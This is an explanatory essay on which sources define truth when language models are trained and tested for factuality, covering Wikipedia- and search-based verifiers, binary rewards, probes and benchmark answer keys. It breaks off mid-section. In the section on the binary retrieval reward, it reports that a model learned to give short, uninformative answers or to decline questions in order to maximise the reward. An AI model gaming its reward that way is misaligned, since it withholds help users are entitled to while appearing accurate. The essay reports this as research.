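# Which sources should define truth when training models to be factual

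## Why does factuality training need a choice of sources?

Factuality training is the part of building a language model in which developers try to make its statements true. A language model is a program that produces text, and the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about medicine, law, history and everyday life. Developers reward the model for correct statements and penalise it for incorrect ones, so they need a way to tell the two apart. A training program can't check most statements about the world directly. It can only compare the model's text with other text, such as an encyclopedia article, a page of search results, a fact-checker's verdict or an expert's list of right answers. The reference source is the text, person or body whose statements count as correct in that comparison. People choose this source, and where sources disagree, their choice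 determines which statements are rewarded.

### How training gets from text to facts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a model through billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from across the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, calls the result a base model. A base model has learned which text is likely, and that depends on truth only insofar as people write true things more often than false ones.

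Removing errors from the training text would reduce a model's false statements but not eliminate them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) grants that any large body of training text contains errors and half-truths, then proves that a base model would make false statements even if the text contained none. The proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A base model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate at sorting, up to some correction terms that are often small. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

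Developers then refine the base model in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, for tasks with a definite right answer, such as maths and code, from an automatic check.

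*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which a program called a verifier uses fixed rules to compare each output with a reference solution and returns a number. This works for a sum, but a page of prose on the causes of the First World War has no reference solution to match. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that nobody has a reliable method for checking a long factual answer both deterministically and accurately.

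Their own substitute, built at Meta, uses a language model to split the answer into atomic claims, single statements that a checker can look up one at a time. A program then searches Google and collects the resulting pages, and a language model judges whether those pages support each claim. The factuality reward, the score for output that passes, depends partly on the share of claims with support. The check takes under five seconds per answer on average, down from two minutes in an earlier version. Speed matters because this kind of training needs a fresh score for every answer the model writes.

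Retrieval means fetching documents that bear on a query. Chatbots with a search mode also use it to read current pages before they answer. In the verifier, retrieval picks the reference source separately for each claim. Google's ranking therefore largely determines which sources claims are checked against, though Google did not design it for that purpose.

The verifier's instructions also matter. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with two existing rewards. One counts the claims that retrieved documents support, and the other checks only whether the answer contradicts those documents. A true claim that no retrieved document mentions gets no credit under the first reward but can pass under the second.

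### One question about rice

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the model answers two days.

The British Food Standards Agency's *Home food fact checker* tells readers to eat leftover rice within 24 hours, because uncooked rice can carry spores of *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, and the spores can survive cooking. *Treat your leftovers right*, from New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, also warns about spores in rice but allows two days. For leftovers in general, the Food Standards Agency says 48 hours, while the US Department of Agriculture says most keep for about four days.

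A verifier will mark "two days" as false if it retrieves the British page and true if it retrieves the New Zealand page. With the American page, the verdict depends on whether the model reading it counts rice among "most leftovers". The verifier only compares the answer with the page and doesn't test the rice itself. If the Food Standards Agency changed the British page, the answer that training treats as correct would change too.

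The agencies base their figures on microbiologists' experiments, so a model that learns to agree with their pages is indirectly connected to the world. That is a good reason to use such pages. But the connection depends on the source, and the training program cannot check that connection.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, put the point formally. "Hallucination" is the field's word for a confident falsehood in a model's output, and they argue that no one can say whether an output contains one without first specifying three things:

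- a reference world *W*, which fixes what counts as true for the task;
- a view *V*, the part of that world the model can see when it answers;
- a conflict policy *P*, which says how to resolve contradictions between sources.

Factuality training needs a choice of sources because different sources can give different verdicts on the same text. Each claim in a model's answer is labelled true, false or unknown according to the chosen source, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. When the task is to summarise a company's earnings report, the source is the report, and outside knowledge may not override it. When the question is who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the source is the official record, which lists Jon Fosse, so a model that answers Haruki Murakami is wrong.

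A source hierarchy is a rule for resolving conflicts between sources by ranking which one prevails. Liu and colleagues concede that such rules may be subjective, and that nobody has a complete reference for what is true on open-ended questions. In practice, the reference will be limited in scope and fixed at a certain date, like a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. They accept that the test then measures consistency with a named source rather than truth itself. They reply to critics that existing tests already work this way implicitly, which seems right.

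Factuality training needs a choice of sources even if the model learns to express doubt or can search the web. Training a model to say "I don't know" or "probably" when it is unsure is worth doing. Kalai and colleagues blame a good deal of hallucination on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, which makes guessing the better strategy. But checking whether a model's 70% confidence is justified means counting how often its answers at that level were correct. That requires an answer key, the set of answers that a test or training set treats as correct, and someone has to choose the sources for that key. A model that searches the web will find both the British page and the New Zealand page, and will still need a rule for choosing between them.

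### Faithful, truthful, or in line with a trusted source

"Factual" can mean several things, and the meaning chosen affects what a model learns from a reward. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this an error because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general knowledge might call it correct.

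*Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) names the properties the two researchers are measuring and adds a third. Faithfulness is a model's tendency to give answers consistent with a specified set of documents, whatever they contain. The paper's example is a recipe for a cow egg omelette. A summary that gets all the steps right is perfectly faithful, even though cows don't lay eggs. Truthfulness is the tendency to give answers consistent with how the world is.

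It is easy to check whether a model has the capital of Germany right, but for a question like whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, pursuing absolute truth may be impractical or even impossible. Bashlovkina and colleagues at Google therefore measure trusted source alignment, a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers on uncertain or controversial matters. For their test set, FactCheckQA, the trusted publishers are fact-checking organisations that have signed up to a common code of principles.

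They draw the three properties as overlapping shapes. Faithfulness, the largest, means agreement with a specified set of documents. Truthfulness sits inside it, as the special case in which those documents are a collection of true knowledge about the world. Trusted source alignment also sits inside faithfulness, since it too means agreement with a body of text. It would lie entirely within truthfulness if trusted publishers made no mistakes, but they do, so a small part falls outside.

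An answer in the small protruding strip repeats a trusted publisher's error, so it is faithful to the source but wrong. If that publisher is the reference source, the wrong answer gets the full reward and a correct answer loses points. The strip's width depends on the publisher and the subject, and it is not drawn to scale.

Developers want models to be truthful, but they can't train for truthfulness directly because nobody has the collection of true world knowledge that would define it. Researchers approximate that collection with knowledge bases, as Bashlovkina and colleagues note, so they actually measure faithfulness to a knowledge base. Similarly, when developers reward a model for agreeing with text, they directly train faithfulness to whatever text they picked.

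### Why sources disagree

The choice of sources matters largely because good sources often disagree, even on plain matters of fact. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a research survey, cites a finding that Google searches return conflicting evidence for a quarter of unambiguous factual questions. These disagreements have different causes, and *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) argues that each cause calls for a different response.

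Some claims are contested, meaning that competent, informed sources disagree about them at the time of asking. For example, Cattan and colleagues' collection includes two pages that disagree about whether fasting is good for people with diabetes. One reports small human studies in which intermittent fasting brought weight loss and lower insulin requirements, while the other advises people with diabetes against the diet. The researchers want the model to describe this disagreement neutrally, but a verifier that uses either page as its reference will reward the model for picking a side.

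Sources also go out of date. A search for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage returned pages giving 35, 37 and 38. Each figure may have been right when its author published it, and the proper response is to prefer the newest. A model's memory also goes out of date. Liu and Roth give the example of a model that still has Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services, although Matt Garman took over in June 2024. Place can matter as much as date. Bashlovkina and colleagues observe that the claim that both female prime ministers have been Conservatives was true in the United Kingdom in 2019 and false there by 2023, and it was never true in New Zealand.

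Sometimes a source is wrong. One page gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*. Another lists 4 April as the start of the season and 30 May as the end, so the earlier page seems to give the date of the last episode instead of the first. Here the model should ignore the incorrect page and give the April date.

In other cases, the question is ambiguous, and conflicting answers can all be right. In police usage, "CI" can stand for confidential informant or circle inspector. "George Washington" can refer to the first president of the United States or to a jazz trombonist born in 1907. Liu and Roth cite research that found more than half of the natural questions in one large collection were ambiguous. An answer key that lists only one reading will penalise correct answers based on another. To separate these cases from contested ones, Cattan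 and colleagues' annotators asked whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once.

The annotators sorted 458 queries with their search results. They found 115 with several compatible answers, 115 with conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 with outdated information, and only five in which a source was plainly wrong. In the remaining 161, the sources agreed. The researchers chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions don't represent everyday searches, and search engines already rank many bad pages low. Even so, only five of the 297 conflicts fit the idea that choosing sources means keeping out liars and cranks.

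Models can recognise why sources conflict, but far from perfectly. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a current model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 406 of the same queries, and it identified the right category 70% of the time. At that accuracy, a verifier that chose its rule by first diagnosing why its sources disagreed would start from the wrong diagnosis in about three cases out of ten.

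The rice example does not fit neatly into any of the categories. The answers compete, since nobody can treat both one day and two days as the limit, but neither agency is obviously mistaken. They may accept different levels of risk, or each may be writing for its own public, in which case a reader in Leeds and a reader in Auckland should get different answers. A developer who wants to reward the model for getting this right has to decide which source to follow, and then decide again for drug side effects, election results and the causes of wars, since there is no reason to expect one body to be the best authority on all of them. It is also unclear what a model learns from being rewarded for "one day". It may learn a fact about rice, or it may learn to prefer British agencies, or to state a disputed figure as though nobody disputed it.

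## What counts as true when a model is trained to be factual?

Published recipes for factuality training treat a statement as true if it agrees with Wikipedia, with pages from a search engine, or with what the model itself already tends to answer. Many combine these. Researchers usually explain at length how they compare an answer with the source, but say little about why they chose that source. The recipes differ sharply in how they treat statements that the source doesn't mention.

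### Checking claims against Wikipedia or the web

The best-known procedure that uses Wikipedia is FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 to measure errors in biographies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A language model, GPT-3.5, first breaks the biography into atomic claims. A smaller model fine-tuned for fact-checking then judges whether the person's Wikipedia article supports each claim. The score is the share of claims supported, so a biography with 15 of its 20 claims supported scores 0.75. The procedure is attractive because it costs less than hiring professional fact-checkers, who needed about nine minutes per biography and cost about $2,000 for 505 biographies.

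FActScore treats a claim that the Wikipedia article omits the same as one the article contradicts. If a cellist's article leaves out a true detail about their childhood, including that detail lowers the score as much as inventing one.

VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) uses a web search instead of an encyclopedia. It extracts the verifiable claims from an answer, searches Google for each one, and has a language model judge whether the results support it. The Meta team sped up this procedure to under five seconds per answer. VeriScore can handle subjects that have no Wikipedia article, but nobody decides in advance which publishers count, so it may check one claim against a health agency's site and the next against a fan site.

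Researchers who use VeriScore as a test often combine two numbers. *Only Say What You Know* uses precision, which is the share of claims that are supported, and helpfulness, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected in a good answer, capped at 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model can't do well by saying very little. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20, on a subject where a good answer has 30, gets 0.75 for precision, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.6 overall.

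Checkers of long answers still usually extract claims, search for evidence, and then judge whether the evidence supports each claim. *EAVer* (2026) describes existing checkers this way and tries to make them more efficient, since related claims often trigger repeated searches for the same people and events.

### From scores to training

Tian and colleagues used FActScore, originally a test, to train models. They chose Wikipedia because its articles are of "relatively consistent and high quality", and they limited their questions to 463 well-known people and 295 medical conditions with Wikipedia pages. For each person, the model wrote ten short biographies. The researchers scored the biographies and labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to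 the other.

With the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the share of correct claims in biographies rose to 88%, from 69% with ordinary fine-tuning. In medical answers it rose from 63% to 81%. But the evaluation also used FActScore to decide which claims were correct, so Wikipedia was the reference source in both training and testing. A model that repeated an error from Wikipedia would have done better in both. Wikipedia will rarely be wrong about the birthplaces of famous cellists, but relying on it is more of a concern in medicine.

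This kind of training uses answers that the model wrote before training began. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers as it changes, and a verifier scores each one. Chen and colleagues at Meta used VeriScore for this, with a reward that has three parts:

*F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* *B*

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number that the search results support. *B* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much the second and third parts count.

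The first part rewards accuracy. On its own, it taught the model to write short answers, because one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. The second part therefore rewards detail. An answer with a single supported claim gets 0.69*λ* from it, and an answer with fifty gets 3.93*λ*. The third part addresses correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, when researchers asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

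With all three parts in place, the rate of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, and answers contained 23% more supported claims. The Meta team trained the model with their fast version of VeriScore and tested it with the original, which is partial evidence that the model hadn't merely adapted to one implementation. But both versions search Google, so the test could not detect a mistake that also appears in Google's results.

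### One point for an answer that nothing contradicts

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler approach, a binary retrieval-augmented reward. An answer gets 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 if the verifier finds any, even one wrong date in a page of otherwise correct prose.

The researchers collect the pages before training starts. They take questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models, and use GPT-4.1 to select those whose replies contain checkable facts. For each question, they search Google and store up to ten pages. They use what they call the "ground-truth response" as the search query. Since WildChat consists of chatbot conversations, this is apparently the chatbot's original reply. If that reply contained a popular error, the search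 would probably return pages that repeat it.

Chen and colleagues define correctness as consistency with "reliable sources" and call the stored pages reliable documents, but they describe no step that checks whether the pages are reliable. The only filter they report drops a question if the search yields fewer than three pages, so Google's ranking otherwise determines which pages count as reliable.

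During training, a program picks the eight passages from the stored pages that best match the words of the answer. The verifier, the language model Qwen3-32B, reads the question, the whole answer and the passages together. It is instructed to treat the search results as world knowledge, and to give full marks to an answer that contains information missing from the passages, as long as nothing in the passages conflicts with it.

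A claim therefore passes if none of the ten pages mentions it. This protects true statements about obscure subjects, which FActScore would mark down, but it also lets through fabricated claims that are too obscure for the pages to address. The rule seems inconsistent with another sentence in the paper, where the researchers call an answer correct if evidence supports everything in it.

"I don't know" also passes, since it contradicts nothing, so a model could get the full reward by never answering. To prevent this, the training algorithm penalises the model for departing from the original model's behaviour. When the researchers set the penalty too low, the model did learn to give short, uninformative answers.

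The researchers summarise their main result for long answers as a fall in Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 76.2% to 45.8%. Those figures come from one test, in which the model writes biographies. Averaged over both tests of long answers, the rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The tests were stricter than the reward because they counted a claim as wrong unless retrieved documents supported it. So the model can't have improved simply by learning to make claims that no document mentions.

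The share of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The researchers graded these answers with the question sets' own answer keys, which can also contain errors, so the verdicts didn't depend on the stored pages. Most of the drop came from the model answering fewer questions. After training, it declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set about people and things of varying fame. When the researchers made it guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had learned much more about when to decline than about the world. In the biographies, the average number of claims similarly fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

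That is a real gain for readers, who see far fewer false statements and lose few true ones, but it may not be easy to reproduce. *Only Say What You Know* reports that training the same model with the binary reward barely changed its average VeriScore, from 65.63 to 65.76. The same reward raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.51 to 68.10. VeriScore also rewards the number of supported claims, but that doesn't obviously explain why the first model hardly improved. A model that keeps its correct claims and drops half of its false ones should score higher on either measure.

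### When the stored page is wrong

We can work out the effect of an error in a stored page from the arithmetic of group relative policy optimisation, the training algorithm that most of the recent recipes use. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, eight in this case. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

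One page gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, but the season started on 4 April. Suppose this is the only stored page that mentions the date, and six of the model's eight answers say 30 May while two say 4 April. The verifier gives each of the six wrong answers a reward of 1 because it finds that they don't contradict the page, and each of the two right answers 0 because it finds that they do. The average reward is 6/8 = 0.75, and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433.

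| Answer | Number of answers | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May (wrong) | 6 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 4 April (right) | 2 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

Training pushes each right answer down three times as hard as it pushes each wrong answer up, and the push gets stronger as right answers become rarer. With seven wrong answers and one right one, the right one has an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight answers are wrong, none differs from the average reward, so the group has no further effect. By then the model has stopped giving the right date, at least in samples of eight.

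The same arithmetic is why the method works well when the page is right. If the page gives 4 April, the two right answers get +1.73 and the six wrong ones get −0.58, so training strongly promotes an answer the model rarely gave. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the page is correct, and the penalty for drifting from the original model slows the change in both cases.

Among ten stored pages, some may give the date as 30 May and others as 4 April. The verifier's instructions don't cover pages that contradict each other, so it might accept one page's date or find a contradiction whichever date the answer gives. In the second case, an answer can earn the point only by leaving the date out. Liu and colleagues ask researchers to specify a policy for such conflicts, but here the result depends on what Qwen3-32B happens to do.

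The harm from this depends on how often the stored pages are misleading. Cattan and colleagues found that plain errors were rare in the searches they examined but outdated pages were more common, and pages that researchers store once and reuse throughout training will become outdated.

### The model as its own reference source

Some training methods use the model's own knowledge instead of outside pages. Tian and colleagues tested one alongside their Wikipedia method. GPT-3.5 turns each claim in an answer into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and a language model answers it 20 times. The researchers then group matching answers and calculate how consistent the 20 answers are.

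Suppose 70% of the answers say 1955 and 30% say 1953. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, then an answer drawn at random has a 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 chance of being right, and the claim's score is 0.58. The text's score is the average of its claims' scores, and training uses preferred and rejected answers as before. The researchers write that the model supplying the confidence "essentially takes the place of the reference text".

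The score would also be 0.58 if 70% of the answers said 1953. It measures how consistently the model gives the same answer to a question, whatever that answer is. Training on it encourages the model to write about things it answers consistently and leave out the rest. This reduces errors, because models are less consistent when they are guessing. With Llama 2, this method raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 69% to 80%, while the Wikipedia method raised it to 88%. With the older Llama 1, a variant that scores each claim by the most common answer's share was about as accurate as the Wikipedia method (82% against 81%), but its biographies contained about ten correct facts each, while the Wikipedia method's contained between fourteen and fifteen.

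A later comparison favoured the model's own knowledge. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025) compared Wikipedia text with text the model had written itself as fine-tuning data. It also tested two ways of filtering the claims in the model's text. One filter keeps a claim if the relevant Wikipedia article supports it. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes internally while processing text) to predict whether a claim is true.

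These are their results for biographies with the model Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Claims supported in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% |
| Model's own text, claims removed at random | 53.4% |
| Model's own text, filtered against Wikipedia | 69.5% |
| Model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% |

Across three models and three subjects, the probe beat the Wikipedia filter by up to eight points, with one near-tie. It did so even though the text that passed the Wikipedia filter was more accurate. The random-removal result shows that much of the improvement over the untrained model comes from writing roughly ten claims instead of 63.

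Newman and colleagues think the probe does better because it removes unfamiliar facts as well as false ones. If a model is fine-tuned on an accurate biography of an obscure botanist it barely encountered in pretraining, the facts won't help it answer questions about anyone else. But the model may learn to give exact dates and places for obscure people, and then make them up when asked about another one. The probe tends to reject details like the botanist's because the model's hidden states don't mark them as known.

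Their data mostly fit this account. The probe's advantage was generally largest for people and subjects that rarely appear in a large collection of web text. But part of that advantage may come from the probe accepting vaguer claims, which are easier to support than precise ones. Claims that only the probe accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed than those that only the Wikipedia filter accepted. The researchers kept the number of claims equal across conditions, but this does not control for how detailed each claim is.

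Neither confidence nor a probe can correct an error that the model has already learned. If many sources taught a model the wrong release date for the season, 30 May, it will give that date consistently, and its hidden states will probably look much as they do for a well-known truth. The claim then passes the filter into the training text. Even if the probe catches the claim, it can only delete it, so the right date won't appear in the training text unless the model wrote it. Newman and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the method only produces useful answers on subjects the model has learned about. They add that a model may have learned less about people of some genders or races, and could learn to decline questions about them more often.

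The probe also depends on outside sources. The researchers trained it on claims labelled true or false by the Wikipedia filter, which they applied to a separate set of people. They used the same filter to score the final models. Wikipedia therefore still defines truth in this experiment, and the probe predicts the filter's labels from inside the model. The researchers acknowledge in footnotes that the filter rejects some true claims.

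### Combining outside sources with the model's knowledge

If unfamiliar facts do harm and the model's own errors need correcting, it makes sense to use an outside source to identify false claims and the model's knowledge to choose which corrections to teach. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with an evaluator called FENCE, which checks each claim against results from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. When FENCE finds a false or unverified claim, the researchers ask the model, without giving it any documents, whether the claim is factual. If the model answers "unknown", they delete the claim. Otherwise they replace it with the correct fact. Training on the revised answers raised the FActScore of Llama3-8B-chat from 51% to 65%.

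The researchers trained FENCE in a way that removed much of the extra disagreement that using three sources instead of one should expose. They started with claims that people had labelled as supported or not by some document, then searched for further documents and kept only those that led to the same verdict as the human label. They reasoned that other documents will usually support a true claim but not an invented one. That seems right for most claims, and the filter keeps bad search results out of the training set, but it also gives the evaluator little practice on cases where a Bing result contradicts the original document.

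In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) move the outside check to before reinforcement learning. They take eight answers to each question from the base model and extract the claims. A verifier compares these with a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025 and labels each one supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for the question. The researchers also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small reward model that estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up. They don't use claims that lack enough information for either purpose.

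The Baidu team calls the method dual-fact alignment because the checklist and the reward model have opposing effects. An answer earns points for covering the checklist and for not contradicting it, which encourages the model to say more. It also earns the average of the reward model's scores for all its claims, which encourages caution. With the checklist alone, Qwen2.5-14B's FActScore rose only from 46.8% to 48.8%. With the reward model alone, it reached 69.6%, but on another test the model's coverage of the relevant facts fell from 66% to 37%. The team's preferred combination reached 61.2%, with coverage slightly up at 68%.

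A fact gets on the checklist only if the base model produced it in one of eight attempts and the July 2025 copy of Wikipedia supports it. A true statement that fails either condition earns no credit on the checklist. Li and colleagues admit that tying training to the base model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes. They rely on the Wikipedia labels to limit this, and describe the remaining risk as a deliberate trade-off because they want the model to express honestly what it has learned rather than learn new facts.

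Several methods from 2026 also train a model to predict what an outside check would find. In *Only Say What You Know*, the model learns to tag each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build its answer from the reliable steps. A step counts as reliable if VeriScore found web support for a large enough share of its claims. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 61.51 to 71.79, more than either reward the researchers compared it with.

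In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) use probes, which read a model's internal states, to supply the reward in training. One probe flags a likely error in the model's text, the model keeps, withdraws or corrects the statement, and another probe scores the result. The probes learned from the judgments of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, and using them costs about a ninetieth as much as using Gemini directly. Truth in this method is therefore defined by Gemini's judgments, based on the pages it found.

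The researchers report 58% fewer hallucinations with Gemma-3-12B, but only 10 of those 58 points come from the trained model making fewer errors. Another 35 come from improvements in later text when corrections are inserted as the model writes, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. A developer who used the trained model without the probes would get a much smaller benefit.

Other recent rewards have less to do with truth. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a training stage that rewards an answer for being relevant, making checkable claims, and matching the model's own written reasoning. A false claim can meet all three conditions. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) covers systems that answer from retrieved documents, and bases its reward on signals from attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier words it draws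 on. The paper treats these signals as evidence of faithfulness, so an answer that accurately repeats a mistaken document would presumably score well.

Another line of work tries to make the verifier more dependable. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim in a model's reasoning against passages from Wikipedia, then deletes the sentences most relevant to the claim from those passages and runs the check again. If the verdict hardly changes, the verifier was probably relying on the claim's wording and not on the evidence, so the verdict gets little weight in training. Verdicts that change a lot get more weight. In a pilot study of three verifiers, the researchers sorted each verifier's verdicts into four groups by how much they depended on the evidence. For all three, the groups that depended more on the evidence were more often correct by human judgment.

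This is a sensible test of whether the verifier has used the passage, but it can't detect a mistake in the passage. Suppose the passage wrongly states that the season came out on 30 May. The verifier strongly supports that date when the sentence is included, but not when it is removed. The verdict therefore counts as highly reliable, and the wrong date gets nearly the full reward.

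## Who decides the correct answers in factuality tests?

Developers test a model to find out whether factuality training has worked, and every test needs an answer key. Depending on the test, researchers write the key themselves or get it from paid annotators, academic experts or professional fact-checkers. Language models increasingly draft or check the answers too. Most of these people remove disputed questions, so a high score is little evidence of how a model behaves when good sources disagree.

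### Researchers who write their own key

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. For each question, they wrote lists of true and false answers and cited a source, often a Wikipedia page. They count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, a standard they compare to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. "Libras have friendly personalities" is therefore false, even if astrologers believe it. "No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so they score informativeness separately.

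TruthfulQA had two outsiders check its answer key. The first saw 100 questions, each with a true and a false answer, and disagreed with the researchers on 7% of them. The second answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and the researchers marked 6% of those answers false. The researchers suspect that the outsiders made some of the mistakes, which is plausible given the short time suggested for each question. But the paper also uses the second person's answers as its measure of human performance, 94%, so it treats the same 6% as both possible error in the key and human error.

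Letting three authors decide the correct answers in TruthfulQA is reasonable because, as Bashlovkina and colleagues point out, common sense can resolve any controversy over its statements. Researchers still use its lists of correct answers. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, copies them into a field called "ground truths".

### Annotators who have to agree

For OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), two people had to agree on each answer. One annotator wrote a question with a short answer and a link to a supporting page. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the second annotator considered the answer indisputable and unlikely to change. The annotators' sources also had to come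 from at least two websites. This left 4,326 questions.

The two-website rule provides less independence than it seems. Wikipedia was one of the sources for about 3,500 of the questions, and a second site may have copied it. The next most common source, with 410 questions, was Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans.

To check the answer key, the researchers gave 1,000 of the questions to a third annotator, whose answers differed from the key 56 times. Fifteen of those differences were grading mistakes and 13 were the annotator's mistakes. The other 28 revealed real problems, so the researchers estimate an error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, for example about whether a distance was by road or by air. Others had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Sometimes reputable sources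 contradicted each other, as History.com and Wikipedia do on the date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, since the original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also dropped 809 questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, so publishers' restrictions partly determine which facts the test covers.

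They then used search-equipped language models to look for conflicts between sources. They corrected the key where they could and otherwise deleted the question, which removed 101 questions with non-numerical answers and 44 with numerical ones. For many of the remaining numerical questions, they replaced the exact answer with a range. The original key gave 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader had marked a model wrong for answering 2,111,532.

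Over these steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4, although the model hadn't changed. The score then fell to 55.6 when the researchers removed some easy questions to keep the test hard. *Thomson* (2026), a paper about a newer family of models, still uses SimpleQA Verified and describes its questions as having "single indisputable answers".

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set of tests from Google that gives a language model a bigger role. For the 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro first proposed answers using a search tool. The researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page supported the answer. Three annotators then checked each answer against the wider web, with instructions to mark it "inaccurate" if reliable sources contradicted it, if they could find no support for it, or if the topic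 was disputed. A question with a disputed answer was therefore dropped, like one with a wrong answer, unless a simple correction could fix it.

Cheng and colleagues require answers to come from Wikipedia because every model has probably seen it in training. That is a good reason if the aim is to test memory, but it excludes true answers that Wikipedia omits. Their annotators also saw Gemini's proposed answer and a link, while SimpleQA's second annotator had to find the answer independently. People may be more likely to accept a plausible wrong answer when they only have to confirm it.

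The same suite has 1,884 questions that models answer with a search engine. Three raters had to agree that each answer was correct, the only possible one, and unlikely to change within five years.

### Grading with search results

Long answers have no fixed answer key. SAFE, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, instead has a language model check each claim against Google Search results, much as VeriScore does. SAFE's verdicts matched those of crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76. That is a good result for an automatic method, but it depends on the researchers' own reading of the web. SAFE has no verdict for disputed claims, so the model must choose "supported" or "not supported" even when the search results conflict.

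*MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process audio, gives its judge model search results but also allows it to rely on its own knowledge. If that knowledge contradicts an answer, the judge should usually mark the answer as a hallucination, even when the search results don't address the point. In such cases the reference source is the judge's own knowledge, which nobody can inspect as they can a web page.

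### Experts, and experts who disagree with them

Specialists wrote the 2,500 very hard, mostly academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The exam tests reasoning as well as knowledge, but the audits of its answer key are unusually detailed. Phan, Gatti and colleagues excluded subjective and moral questions and asked reviewers to screen the rest, but reviewers didn't have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes.

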